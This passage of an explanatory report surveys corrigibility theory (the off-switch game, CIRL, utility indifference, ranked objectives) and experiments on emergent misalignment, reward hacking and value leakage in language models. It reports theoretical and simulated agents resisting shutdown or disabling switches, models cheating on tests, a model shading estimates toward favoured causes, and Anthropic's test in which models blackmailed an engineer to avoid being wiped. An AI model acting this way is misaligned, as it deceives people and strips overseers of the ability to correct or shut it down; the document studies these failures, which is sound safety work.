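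Planning for the least favourable objective can protect people when their stated objective omits something, but it makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the greenhouse agent suspects that the grower's rule is incomplete. The heater's fumes kill the bees, which may be worth 60 points to the grower. Stems also break under the cloth, which the grower may count as a loss of 20 points. The table shows the expected utility of each action under three readings of what the grower wants.

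| Action | Rule as written | Bees count | Bees and stems count | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Lay cloth | 81.5 | 81.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 8.5 |
| Run the heater | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 51.5 |

If the agent considers only the first two readings, it lays cloth, which scores 81.5 under both. This saves the grower 51.5 points if the bees matter and loses 8.5 if they don't. Once the agent also considers the third reading, it does nothing, because the lowest score for doing nothing, 70, is now higher than the lowest score for any other action. If the written rule was right, the grower loses 20 points a night. A new reading can lower an action's lowest score but never raise it, so an agent that can imagine many objections to everything except inaction will do very little.

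The agent could instead minimise its largest regret. It would then lay cloth, which scores within 8.5 points of the best action under every reading. This avoids the difficulty in the chimpanzee trial because regrets, unlike the lowest scores, don't depend on where each reading sets its zero.

Both rules tolerate small errors in the scores. If every score in every reading is wrong by at most ε, an action's lowest score changes by at most ε and its largest regret by at most 2ε. But neither rule corrects for a reading the agent has left out, so an agent that never considers the bees will run the heater.

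### Robust regret in language-model training

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use worst-case regret to limit the over-optimisation of reward models. For each prompt, they consider every set of true rewards whose differences from the reward model's scores add up to at most δ over all possible answers.

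Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. A plain maximiser always gives the first answer. A model that maximises its worst-case value gives the first and second answers equally often, because in the worst case, the answer it gives most often loses the full 2 points. A model that minimises its largest regret gives the first answer 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. Its regret is at most 0.75, and reaches that if either of those answers is worth 2 points more than its score.

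Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all answers correctly, minimising regret does at least as well as maximising worst-case value. But in that case, always giving the top-ranked answer would do better than either, so the theorem compares two cautious methods under a condition where neither is needed.

The experiment is more informative. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on one reward model and scored it with a larger reward model, which stood in for human preferences. At its best point in training, the regret method had raised that score by 1.43, compared with 1.27 for the best standard method and 0.79 for maximising worst-case value. A simpler version of the regret method raised it by 1.17, less than two standard methods did.

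The team also used the judge to estimate δ and tune other settings, so the method, like early stopping, needs a measure of quality besides the reward model. It doesn't replace early stopping, since the judge's score can still fall late in training. If δ is too small, some errors fall outside the plausible set. If it is extremely large, the optimal policy under the theory is to choose almost uniformly among all possible strings, nearly all of which are gibberish.

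### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Designers can also correct an objective after seeing what it leads to, as with the interactive proxy of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this by adding a learned correction to the written reward. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent trains on the current reward.
2. People compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which might imitate human experts.
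3. A neural network adjusts the correction to fit their preferences.

In one test, an agent has to water tomatoes, but visiting a sprinkler makes all of them look watered. The written reward depends on how the tomatoes look, so the agent goes to the sprinkler. The reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes, but a person would prefer its run, so the written reward ranks the two runs wrongly.

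Comparing two runs does not show which part of the reward is wrong. The method is designed to leave the reward unchanged for runs that the reward already ranks correctly. When the reward ranks two runs wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. This suits rewards that overrate bad behaviour, which are the ones a maximiser exploits.

The method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and tomato watering. It usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, so the tests don't show whether people would notice the failures. When they trained an agent on the repaired insulin reward for longer than during the repairs, its performance eventually fell. The comparisons had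 corrected only the behaviour that agents had already tried, so an agent trained for longer could still find other errors.

The simulated agents had no way to resist these repairs, but a more capable agent might resist them for the reasons that lead agents to preserve their goals.

### Why uncertainty can make an agent accept shutdown

An assistance game is a model in which an agent tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing exactly what that function is. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple version, the off-switch game, to show that such an agent can have a reason to let the person switch it off.

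Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth 10 points to a person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the person knows which value is correct.

| The robot's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait and let the person decide | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

In general, a person who knows the action's value u allows it only if u is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never less than zero or the average of u. If the robot is certain that u is positive, it gains nothing by waiting.

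The person may also decide wrongly. If this happens a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot should still wait unless e is above 46 per cent. This safeguard tolerates a lot of human error if the robot is right about what the person might want.

### When the true reward is missing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which the robot is wrong about the person's reward. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for this kind of assistance game. In one example, the robot knows everything about the person's reward except a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its main plan is worth 2 − 52θ, but in one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot think the plan is worth 2 + 52θ.

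| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main plan, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Main plan, according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Safe alternative | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down partway through the main plan | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot starts the main plan whatever the person recommends, because it values the plan above 1 for either value of θ. If the person then orders a shutdown, the robot ignores the order, because it believes shutting down would be wrong for either value of θ. It therefore treats the order as a mistake and learns nothing from it.

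In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The other cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the robot should have been uncertain about the formula as well as θ. Even a little uncertainty would have been enough. Suppose the robot assigns a 1 per cent probability to the main plan being worth −50 and 99 per cent to its being worth 54. Its model also has the person choosing at random between "continue" and "shut down" 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise giving the right order. An order to shut down then raises the probability that the plan is worth −50 to 67 per cent. The expected value of continuing falls to about −15 points, so the robot shuts down.

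This reply works only if the robot gives the true value function some probability, since no order can raise a probability of zero. Carey argues that an agent can't feasibly reason about every possible value function, so its designers will have to use approximations, any of which might leave out something important.

A test of the robot's model can have the same weakness. Milli and colleagues suggested that the robot obey for a trial period, and then permanently if its model predicts the person's orders badly. Carey describes a robot that passes this test even though it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The person always chooses the good action, and the robot's predictions are always correct because it treats the two actions as the same. After the trial, it always takes the bad action.

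An agent that learns people's preferences can also lose its reason to defer to them. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an essay presenting arguments from MIRI, warns that an agent might work out what it would eventually conclude about those preferences and act on that immediately. It would then ignore people who told it that its learning process was faulty.

Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. In the example, a robot that must obey shutdown orders gives an average result of 0.9 when the person first recommends the safe alternative, then orders a shutdown if the robot doesn't take it. But if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works, it takes that route. So the agent must also have no reason to avoid or remove the module.

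### Utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In *Utility indifference*, one of the first proposals for such a system, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless its goal made it indifferent to the explosion. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should want to keep such a switch working even if it can rewrite itself.

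*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent makes ten cars per step and gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. It can instead make nine cars and use the remaining effort to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. The agent lobbies for a delay because it can get 20 points per step before the button press and only 10 afterwards.

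Raising the value of an electric car after the press to 2 points makes the periods before and after the press equally good, and the simulated agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 points it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Smaller errors should be harmless, because the agent gives up a car worth 2 points to lobby and moves the press by only 0.6 of a step. Ignoring discounting, lobbying is worthwhile only if a step before the press and a step after it differ by more than 3.3 points, so any electric car value between about 1.7 and 2.3 points would prevent it.

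A fixed balance doesn't last, however. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* points out that a setback in the agent's ordinary work can make it prefer to have the button pressed.

When the button is pressed, utility indifference recalculates the agent's compensation as the utility it could have expected without the press minus the utility it can expect after it. The agent's total expected utility is therefore the same either way. With this compensation, Holtman's agent did not lobby at any lobbying strength tested, and Holtman proves that it accepts correction in a broad class of simulated worlds.

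But even a small incentive can lead an indifferent agent to interfere with its shutdown button. When disabling the button reduced car production by 1 per cent for one step, Holtman's agent left it alone. When disabling or pressing the button increased production by 1 per cent, the agent did so. Carey found the same weakness in a simple version of indifference, and suggests that an agent might take a shutdown button apart to use the materials for something else.

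The simulations revealed other failures:

- With compensation at 90 per cent of the correct amount, the agent lobbied a little.
- Even with the correct compensation, it planned as if nobody would ever press the button. It invested in petrol-car equipment that it would never use, and did not protect the equipment it would need for electric cars.
- It did not care whether a second production line had a working stop function. An extra penalty corrected this and protected the electric-car equipment.
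- It gave up its compensation rule in return for six extra petrol cars.

An agent that calculates its expected utility assuming that nobody will press the button can also go wrong. Suppose it starts a project with an even chance of success and arranges to frighten its operators into pressing the button if the project fails. The button then stays unpressed only if the project succeeds, so the agent becomes certain of success. Holtman's version avoids this by basing the compensation on the actual state of the world when someone presses the button, so a failed project still counts as a failure.

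Holtman recommends making any interference with the button require a lot of resources. For example, the agent could keep its ordinary goal only while it receives regular messages with a cryptographic signature that would be very hard for it to forge. An error in the compensation is then harmless if the agent would gain less from interfering than it would lose by using those resources.

### Why few utility functions permit correction

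A counting argument shows why such designs need special terms or penalties. Suppose an agent cares only about which of three rooms it ends up in. If it accepts correction, people will send it to room A. If it disables the correction, it can go to any of the three, including A, so accepting is among its best choices only if it prefers no other room to A. If its ranking has no ties, this holds for one-third of the possible rankings, or 1/n with n rooms. Accepting is never strictly better than disabling. An agent that would accept being sent to any of the rooms must value them all equally, so it has no useful goal.

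A utility function could instead distinguish between reaching A with a correction and reaching A without one. But accepting the correction would then be strictly best for at most 1/(n + 1) of the rankings.

These fractions count every ranking equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. The argument also assumes there is no penalty for disabling the correction. If the penalty is k points, the agent accepts being sent to any room worth at most k points less than its favourite. By the 2ε bound, a penalty above 2ε is therefore enough to stop an agent with errors of at most ε from resisting the correct goal in a single decision.

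The argument assumes that the correction is fixed. An agent that can influence which correction people choose may first persuade them to choose one it prefers, and then readily accept it.

### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method for changing an agent's goal so that the agent accepts corrections. The method first gives the agent a way to refuse corrections from the proper channel without losing reward, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to prevent them by other means. The method then adds a new reward that makes the agent choose not to refuse.

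Suppose an agent is about to do something worth 10 points under its original goal, and people will want to stop it. It can unplug the off switch, which loses it 1 point, or refuse the stop order, which loses it nothing.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, refuse the order | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept the order | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse any order | 9 | 9 |
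| Unplug the switch, accept any order | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed goal scores each choice by its expected value under the original goal if the agent refused the order, then adds a small bonus, here 0.5, for accepting. The agent maximises only the immediate reward, so the losses it would suffer after a correction don't affect its choice. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no intrinsic value on avoiding updates, and that it doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives.

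In a small simulated world, Hudson tested agents that had to cross two tiles that could shut them down, only one of which was authorised to. With the authorised tile active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in about 90 per cent of runs, the same rate at which the tile sent the shutdown signal. Agents with ordinary goals, or with a bonus for shutting down, did so in fewer than 10 per cent. An agent that had no way to refuse shutdown usually disabled the authorised tile in advance, which supports giving agents a way to refuse without penalty.

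Errors in the agent's predictions don't change the bonus for accepting, because the same prediction applies whether it accepts or refuses. But the agent will unplug the switch if it overestimates the value of doing so by more than 1 point relative to leaving the switch alone. The method also doesn't rule out actions that happen to block corrections at no loss to the agent.

To extend the method to any new agents that the first one builds, designers need to list the actions that would create agents that resist correction. An action missing from that list would not be penalized, much as an ordinary objective does not account for anything its designers left out.

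### Ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an agent five utility functions. In descending order of weight, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a breach of the safety rules. The best policy in the basic model always waits for approval, so this safety requires someone to review every action.

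Nayebi also limits the probability that an agent with learned utility functions acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or causes an avoidable side effect. In a single decision,

probability of failure ≤ C × (ε_plan + 4ε_model).

Here ε_plan is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in its weighted total. C is smaller when the safety rules have wider margins. The paper's abstract mentions mean squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every situation, which is much harder to check.

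Suppose the weights are 25, 14, 13, 12 and 1, every utility lies between −1 and 1, and any side effect incurs the full penalty. Then C is about 0.28. If planning is perfect and the weighted total is wrong by 0.1, the probability of failure is at most 11 per cent. But the weights also multiply errors in the individual utilities. If each of the five is wrong by 0.01, the total can be wrong by 0.65, and the upper limit on the probability of failure rises to 74 per cent. Multiplying the four safety weights by ten lowers that limit only to 62 per cent.

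The theorem for longer tasks is much more restrictive. It requires each safety margin to exceed the most that later rewards could change the agent's choice. Whatever weights the designers choose, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/11, which means the agent gives the next step less than a tenth of the weight it gives the present one. The limit on failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.09 and ten steps, it includes a factor of nearly 3 billion, because a heavily discounted failure late in the task barely lowers the plan's value at the start. Nayebi's ranking might still work in longer tasks, but this proof gives almost no assurance that it would work despite small learning errors.

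## What happens when trained neural networks are perturbed

The agents in the theory have a utility function that an error can alter. A trained neural network usually has no line of code that defines one. It consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the network behaves as its developers want. The network uses these weights to turn each input into intermediate numbers, called activations, and then into an output. Researchers can perturb the activations, the weights, or the data and rewards used in training. Whether the theory can predict the results depends on whether a network has anything like a utility function.

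### Whether every system maximises something

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports this less than it seems to. For any agent, one can write a utility function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what it would in fact do after a given history, and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises such a function. Knowing only that a system maximises some utility function therefore gives us no information about what it will try to bring about.

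If a grower finds the heater cold after a frost, a utility function that rewards leaving the heater off fits the agent's behaviour exactly, but that function was fitted after the event and doesn't predict what the agent will do the next night.

The critics who make this argument note that mapping software searches for good routes without trying to gain power or resources. They suggest that a more capable system might also be designed to get its useful properties from the way it reasons, without looking up a goal. It would then make no sense to ask what happens if the system's utility function is slightly wrong. The critics don't claim to know how to build such a system.

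Defenders of the theory reply that the theorem describes agents that already pursue goals and doesn't need to prove that all agents do. They expect people to build goal-directed agents because such agents are useful, and perhaps even necessary for protection against other people's dangerous AI. A system that nobody designed to have goals might also acquire them in training. Training that grades results tends to remove odd habits such as running in circles, leaving behavior that looks more like the pursuit of outcomes. Critics point out that this argument, though good, rests on facts about training rather than on the theorem.

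The dispute is therefore empirical. A utility function usefully describes a network if fitting it to some of the network's choices lets us predict other choices, especially in a different kind of task.

### Preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model repeatedly chose between two outcomes, presented in both orders to cancel any habit of picking the first. The team then fitted a utility to each outcome and tested these utilities on choices left out of the fit.

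The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average of the values they gave its possible results, as expected utility requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

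Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of how models answer surveys, challenged this result by comparing the same 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale that forced a choice, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

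An agent that valued one life ten times as much as another should not become indifferent because the question includes a neutral option. But GPT-4o may have learned that the neutral answer is the acceptable one, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. The experiment shows that the exchange rate depends on how the question is asked, but it does not show which answer would guide the model's actions.

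In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested actions more directly. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which were written for high-ranked outcomes and which for low-ranked ones.

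If an expected-utility maximiser believed the prompt, it would write better for the outcome it preferred. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against none | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
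| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out the explanations that the models were already doing their best or that the judges could not tell good work from bad. The last suggests that plainly harmful consequences can affect the work, even if finer differences in a model's ranking do not.

Other tests find that preferences change with the task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models cared more about the environment and a partner's payoff in questionnaires than in strategic games. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), utilities inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do. A developer who wants to know U′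 should therefore observe a model's choices in the task it will do.

There is also evidence that models' values affect work where they should not. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The team then swapped the sides and compared the answers. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that benefited the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots and revised its estimate down to 36 million, just below a threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly asserting that it was being honest.

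Claude models also gave a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than in OpenAI. In an exploratory test, models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is hard to reconcile with the null result for writing, possibly because shifting an estimate or completing a transfer brings about the outcome in one obvious step, whereas better writing only improves the odds in a competition. Many of the biases were small, and Betley and colleagues don't assume that a model pursues the same values in other settings.

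Some developers build an agent's evaluator by asking a language model what a user would pay for various things. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function reproduces such answers. For example, the difference between a model's prices for two items should equal its estimate of the payment that would make the user willing to swap them, but the answers don't follow this rule. U′ for such an evaluator depends on how the agent words its questions.

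Language models' preferences are therefore consistent within one kind of question but only loosely connected across kinds. A bound such as 2ε can apply within a task where one function predicts the model's choices, but using it for another task requires checking that the same function still fits.

### Changing activations

The clearest case of moving a network's target is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a small network trained to solve mazes. During training, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three distances, including that from the cheese to the fork in the path, predicted which it would do with 82 per cent accuracy, compared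 with 71 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

The network has 32,768 activations about halfway through, arranged in 128 grids that correspond roughly to the maze. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. When the team set a single activation in one grid to a large positive value, the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

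This resembles a wrong referent, the error that made the greenhouse agent heat weeds. The network still finds its way through the maze competently, but "cheese" now points to the wrong place. However, the likeness is only partial:

- The edit worked best for places near the usual route to the top-right corner and failed for some others.
- Editing all 11 grids worked only slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track it.
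- The network had at least two targets before anyone touched it, and which one it pursued depended on the maze.

In the theory, an interpreter that misreads a term redirects the whole agent. Here, several partly redundant mechanisms each had some influence, so an error in one shifted the balance among them. The edit was also not random, since the team chose the grid by inspection and tuned the size of the change on a sample maze.

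Later work edited a network's plans instead of its targets. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that learned the game by trial and error and represents its planned action for each square. When researchers edited these representations to insert a particular detour, the network tended to follow it. They used random edits of the same size as a control. The detour edits correspond to a fault in the planner, because the network still solves the puzzle but by a worse route. They also show that a "model-free" learner can develop a planner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains how the parts of such a network extend a plan from one square to the next.

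In language models, the most informative edits concern character. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from how the model represented the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including computer code and sport, overlapped hundreds of times more than expected by chance.

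Adding this pattern to the activations of the untouched model made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The rate rose with the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4 per cent. A random addition of the same size had no such effect. Incoherent answers were not counted as harmful.

The perturbation seems to have changed which kind of speaker the model imitates, rather than reversing its objective. The result looks a little like a reversed sign, because the model's abilities survive while its conduct gets worse. But a maximiser with a reversed objective would look for the worst answer every time, and more than half of this model's answers did not count as harmful even at the strongest setting. All the measurements come from one model, so other models may organise character differently.

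### Changing weights

Cosmic rays and faulty chips can flip bits in a network's weights, just as they could change the greenhouse agent's fuel charge. Suppose a weight of 0.02 is stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.6 per cent. Flipping its sign bit gives −0.02, which will usually make little difference in a model with billions of weights. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about 7 × 10³⁶, which is so much larger than the other numbers in the calculation that the output would probably be nonsense.

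None of these errors is aimed at a goal. Random damage will probably lower a network's performance long before it gives the network a new goal, because the network can change in billions of directions and few of them alter its behavior while leaving its abilities intact. Nadaf measured how directly various small weight changes push the model towards misaligned answers, on a scale where 1 is the most direct push possible. A first training step on insecure code scored 0.019, while a random change scored 0.000003.

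A first training step on ordinary, harmless chat scored 0.023, so the measurement can't distinguish harmful training from harmless training. It does support the claim that random changes have little effect on behavior, but only for small changes, not the enormous one caused by a flipped exponent.

A single wrong bit is more dangerous in the program that trains a network than in the network itself. The sign error in OpenAI's GPT-2 code was an example. Training amplified the error by pushing every weight in a coordinated direction, which a random hardware fault cannot do.

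Deliberate edits to the weights can also fail to change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, had made Nadaf's model misaligned. Three different attempts to cut the reckless pattern out of the weights left the model misaligned. In the most precise attempt, about 97 per cent of the pattern formed again within the part that the edit had cleared. Goertzel hopes to build this kind of regrowth into an AI's goals, but here the trait that survived was unwanted.

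### Narrow training with broad effects

Changes to training data can have much wider effects than random damage. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the answers did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators. This behaviour, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight questions they had picked out and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same faulty code as material for a security course.

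The training examples gave wrong answers to requests for code and covered nothing else. But a network uses the same weights for every subject, so a change made for one can alter the rest. If a utility function instead stored a separate score for each kind of answer, changing the scores for code would not affect the others. The security-course control also suggests that the model learned something about the kind of author who would write such code, since the code was the same in both cases.

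Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common the effect is. They trained GPT-4o and 12 openly available models on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code as a control. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times. One opening was about what the speaker would do after someone betrayed them. A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described armed revenge.

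GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the other 12 models, only two showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three more showed it in one run. The table gives the difference in alignment between the insecure and secure versions on a ten-point scale.

| Model | Weights | First run | Second run | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |
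| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect may occur only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Their figures suggest that larger models tend to be more susceptible, but do not support a sharp threshold. Llama-3.1-70B changed more on average than Qwen3-235B and counts as inconsistent only because its first result was not statistically significant.

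The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned to write the insecure code. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. As with over-optimised reward models, developers need a separate test to know when to stop. Early stopping can also leave the misalignment present but hidden. When given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common remedies can hide the problem so that it appears only in response to particular triggers.

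Some of the evidence is fragile. In Nadaf's experiment, the control failed. Models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the security-course version. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

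### Whether misaligned models share a new goal

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models after training on thirteen datasets. Versions with the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. This counts against the idea that narrow training reverses a single stored objective, because every misaligned version of a model should then misbehave in the same ways, whatever data caused the reversal. The fact that GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably also counts against this idea.

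The different versions share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts that carry information between words, by how much they contributed to misaligned answers. Three of the top five were the same in every version tested. In Nadaf's experiment, blocking the reckless pattern throughout training reduced harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to none in 2,100 answers, while blocking a random pattern changed nothing. But blocking the reckless pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it is not yet a practical remedy.

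Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on each question before harmful fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. The effect of an error in the training data therefore depends on what the network has already learned, so it cannot be predicted from a measure of the error alone. The same was true of the reward errors that Shang and colleagues studied.

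### Rewards that teach cheating

Faulty rewards can have similar effects. When a training task contains a loophole, such as a test that a program can pass without doing the work, a model may learn to exploit it. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirmed this in a simple, publicly available training environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Control runs in a version without the loophole produced less misalignment.

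This is a corrupted reward signal. A perfect maximiser of the faulty reward would exploit the loophole wherever it appeared, but would have no reason to misbehave where doing so brought no reward. The trained models misbehaved there too. An analysis of which outcomes the reward overrates would therefore have predicted the cheating but not the unrewarded misbehaviour.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly permit or request the cheating. The model still learns to cheat, but *Shallow Beliefs* confirms that the misalignment spreads less. This fits the security-course result, since in both cases an innocent explanation for the same behaviour limits what the model learns from it.

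The innocent explanation apparently has to be in the prompt. The same researchers tried to implant such a belief beforehand by training the model on artificial documents. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had accepted the belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. Developers thus can't assume that a belief the model can state will affect how it learns from later rewards.

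### Models that act to keep their goals

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models assign low utility to having their values changed. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and fitted utilities to those futures too. The larger the model, the lower the utility it assigned to reversals of its stronger preferences. This is what the argument for goal preservation predicts, but the evidence comes from answers to a questionnaire. The team does not claim that the models resist such changes, and the results of Zhou and Ackerman are a reason to doubt that such a ranking would drive action by itself.

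Anthropic's blackmail test comes closer to measuring action. It gives a model a goal, such as serving American interests, and access to email at a fictional company. The model learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of reasoning in which the model argued that it could not serve its goal once decommissioned, which is close to Omohundro's argument.

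People disagree about what the blackmail scenario shows. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Because the scenario was built to be vivid, its blackmail rate doesn't estimate how often models would blackmail people in actual use. It does show that the tested models could reason their way to blackmail without anyone asking them to.

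Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause of the misbehaviour was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though none of the stories was about the test.

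An agent protecting a fixed utility function should behave the same way whatever the scenario calls it. The goal the model defended also came from the prompt, so the test is weak evidence about whether a model would defend values it acquired in training. But a model that blackmails an engineer because it is continuing a story does as much harm as one protecting its goal. The explanation matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because stories would be unlikely to stop an agent that had correctly calculated that blackmail served its interests.

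### When alignment training generalises

The same study compared ways of removing the behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer a current model. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 0 | 22% |
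| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that also explain the model's values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |
| The advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | About 3 million | 19% |

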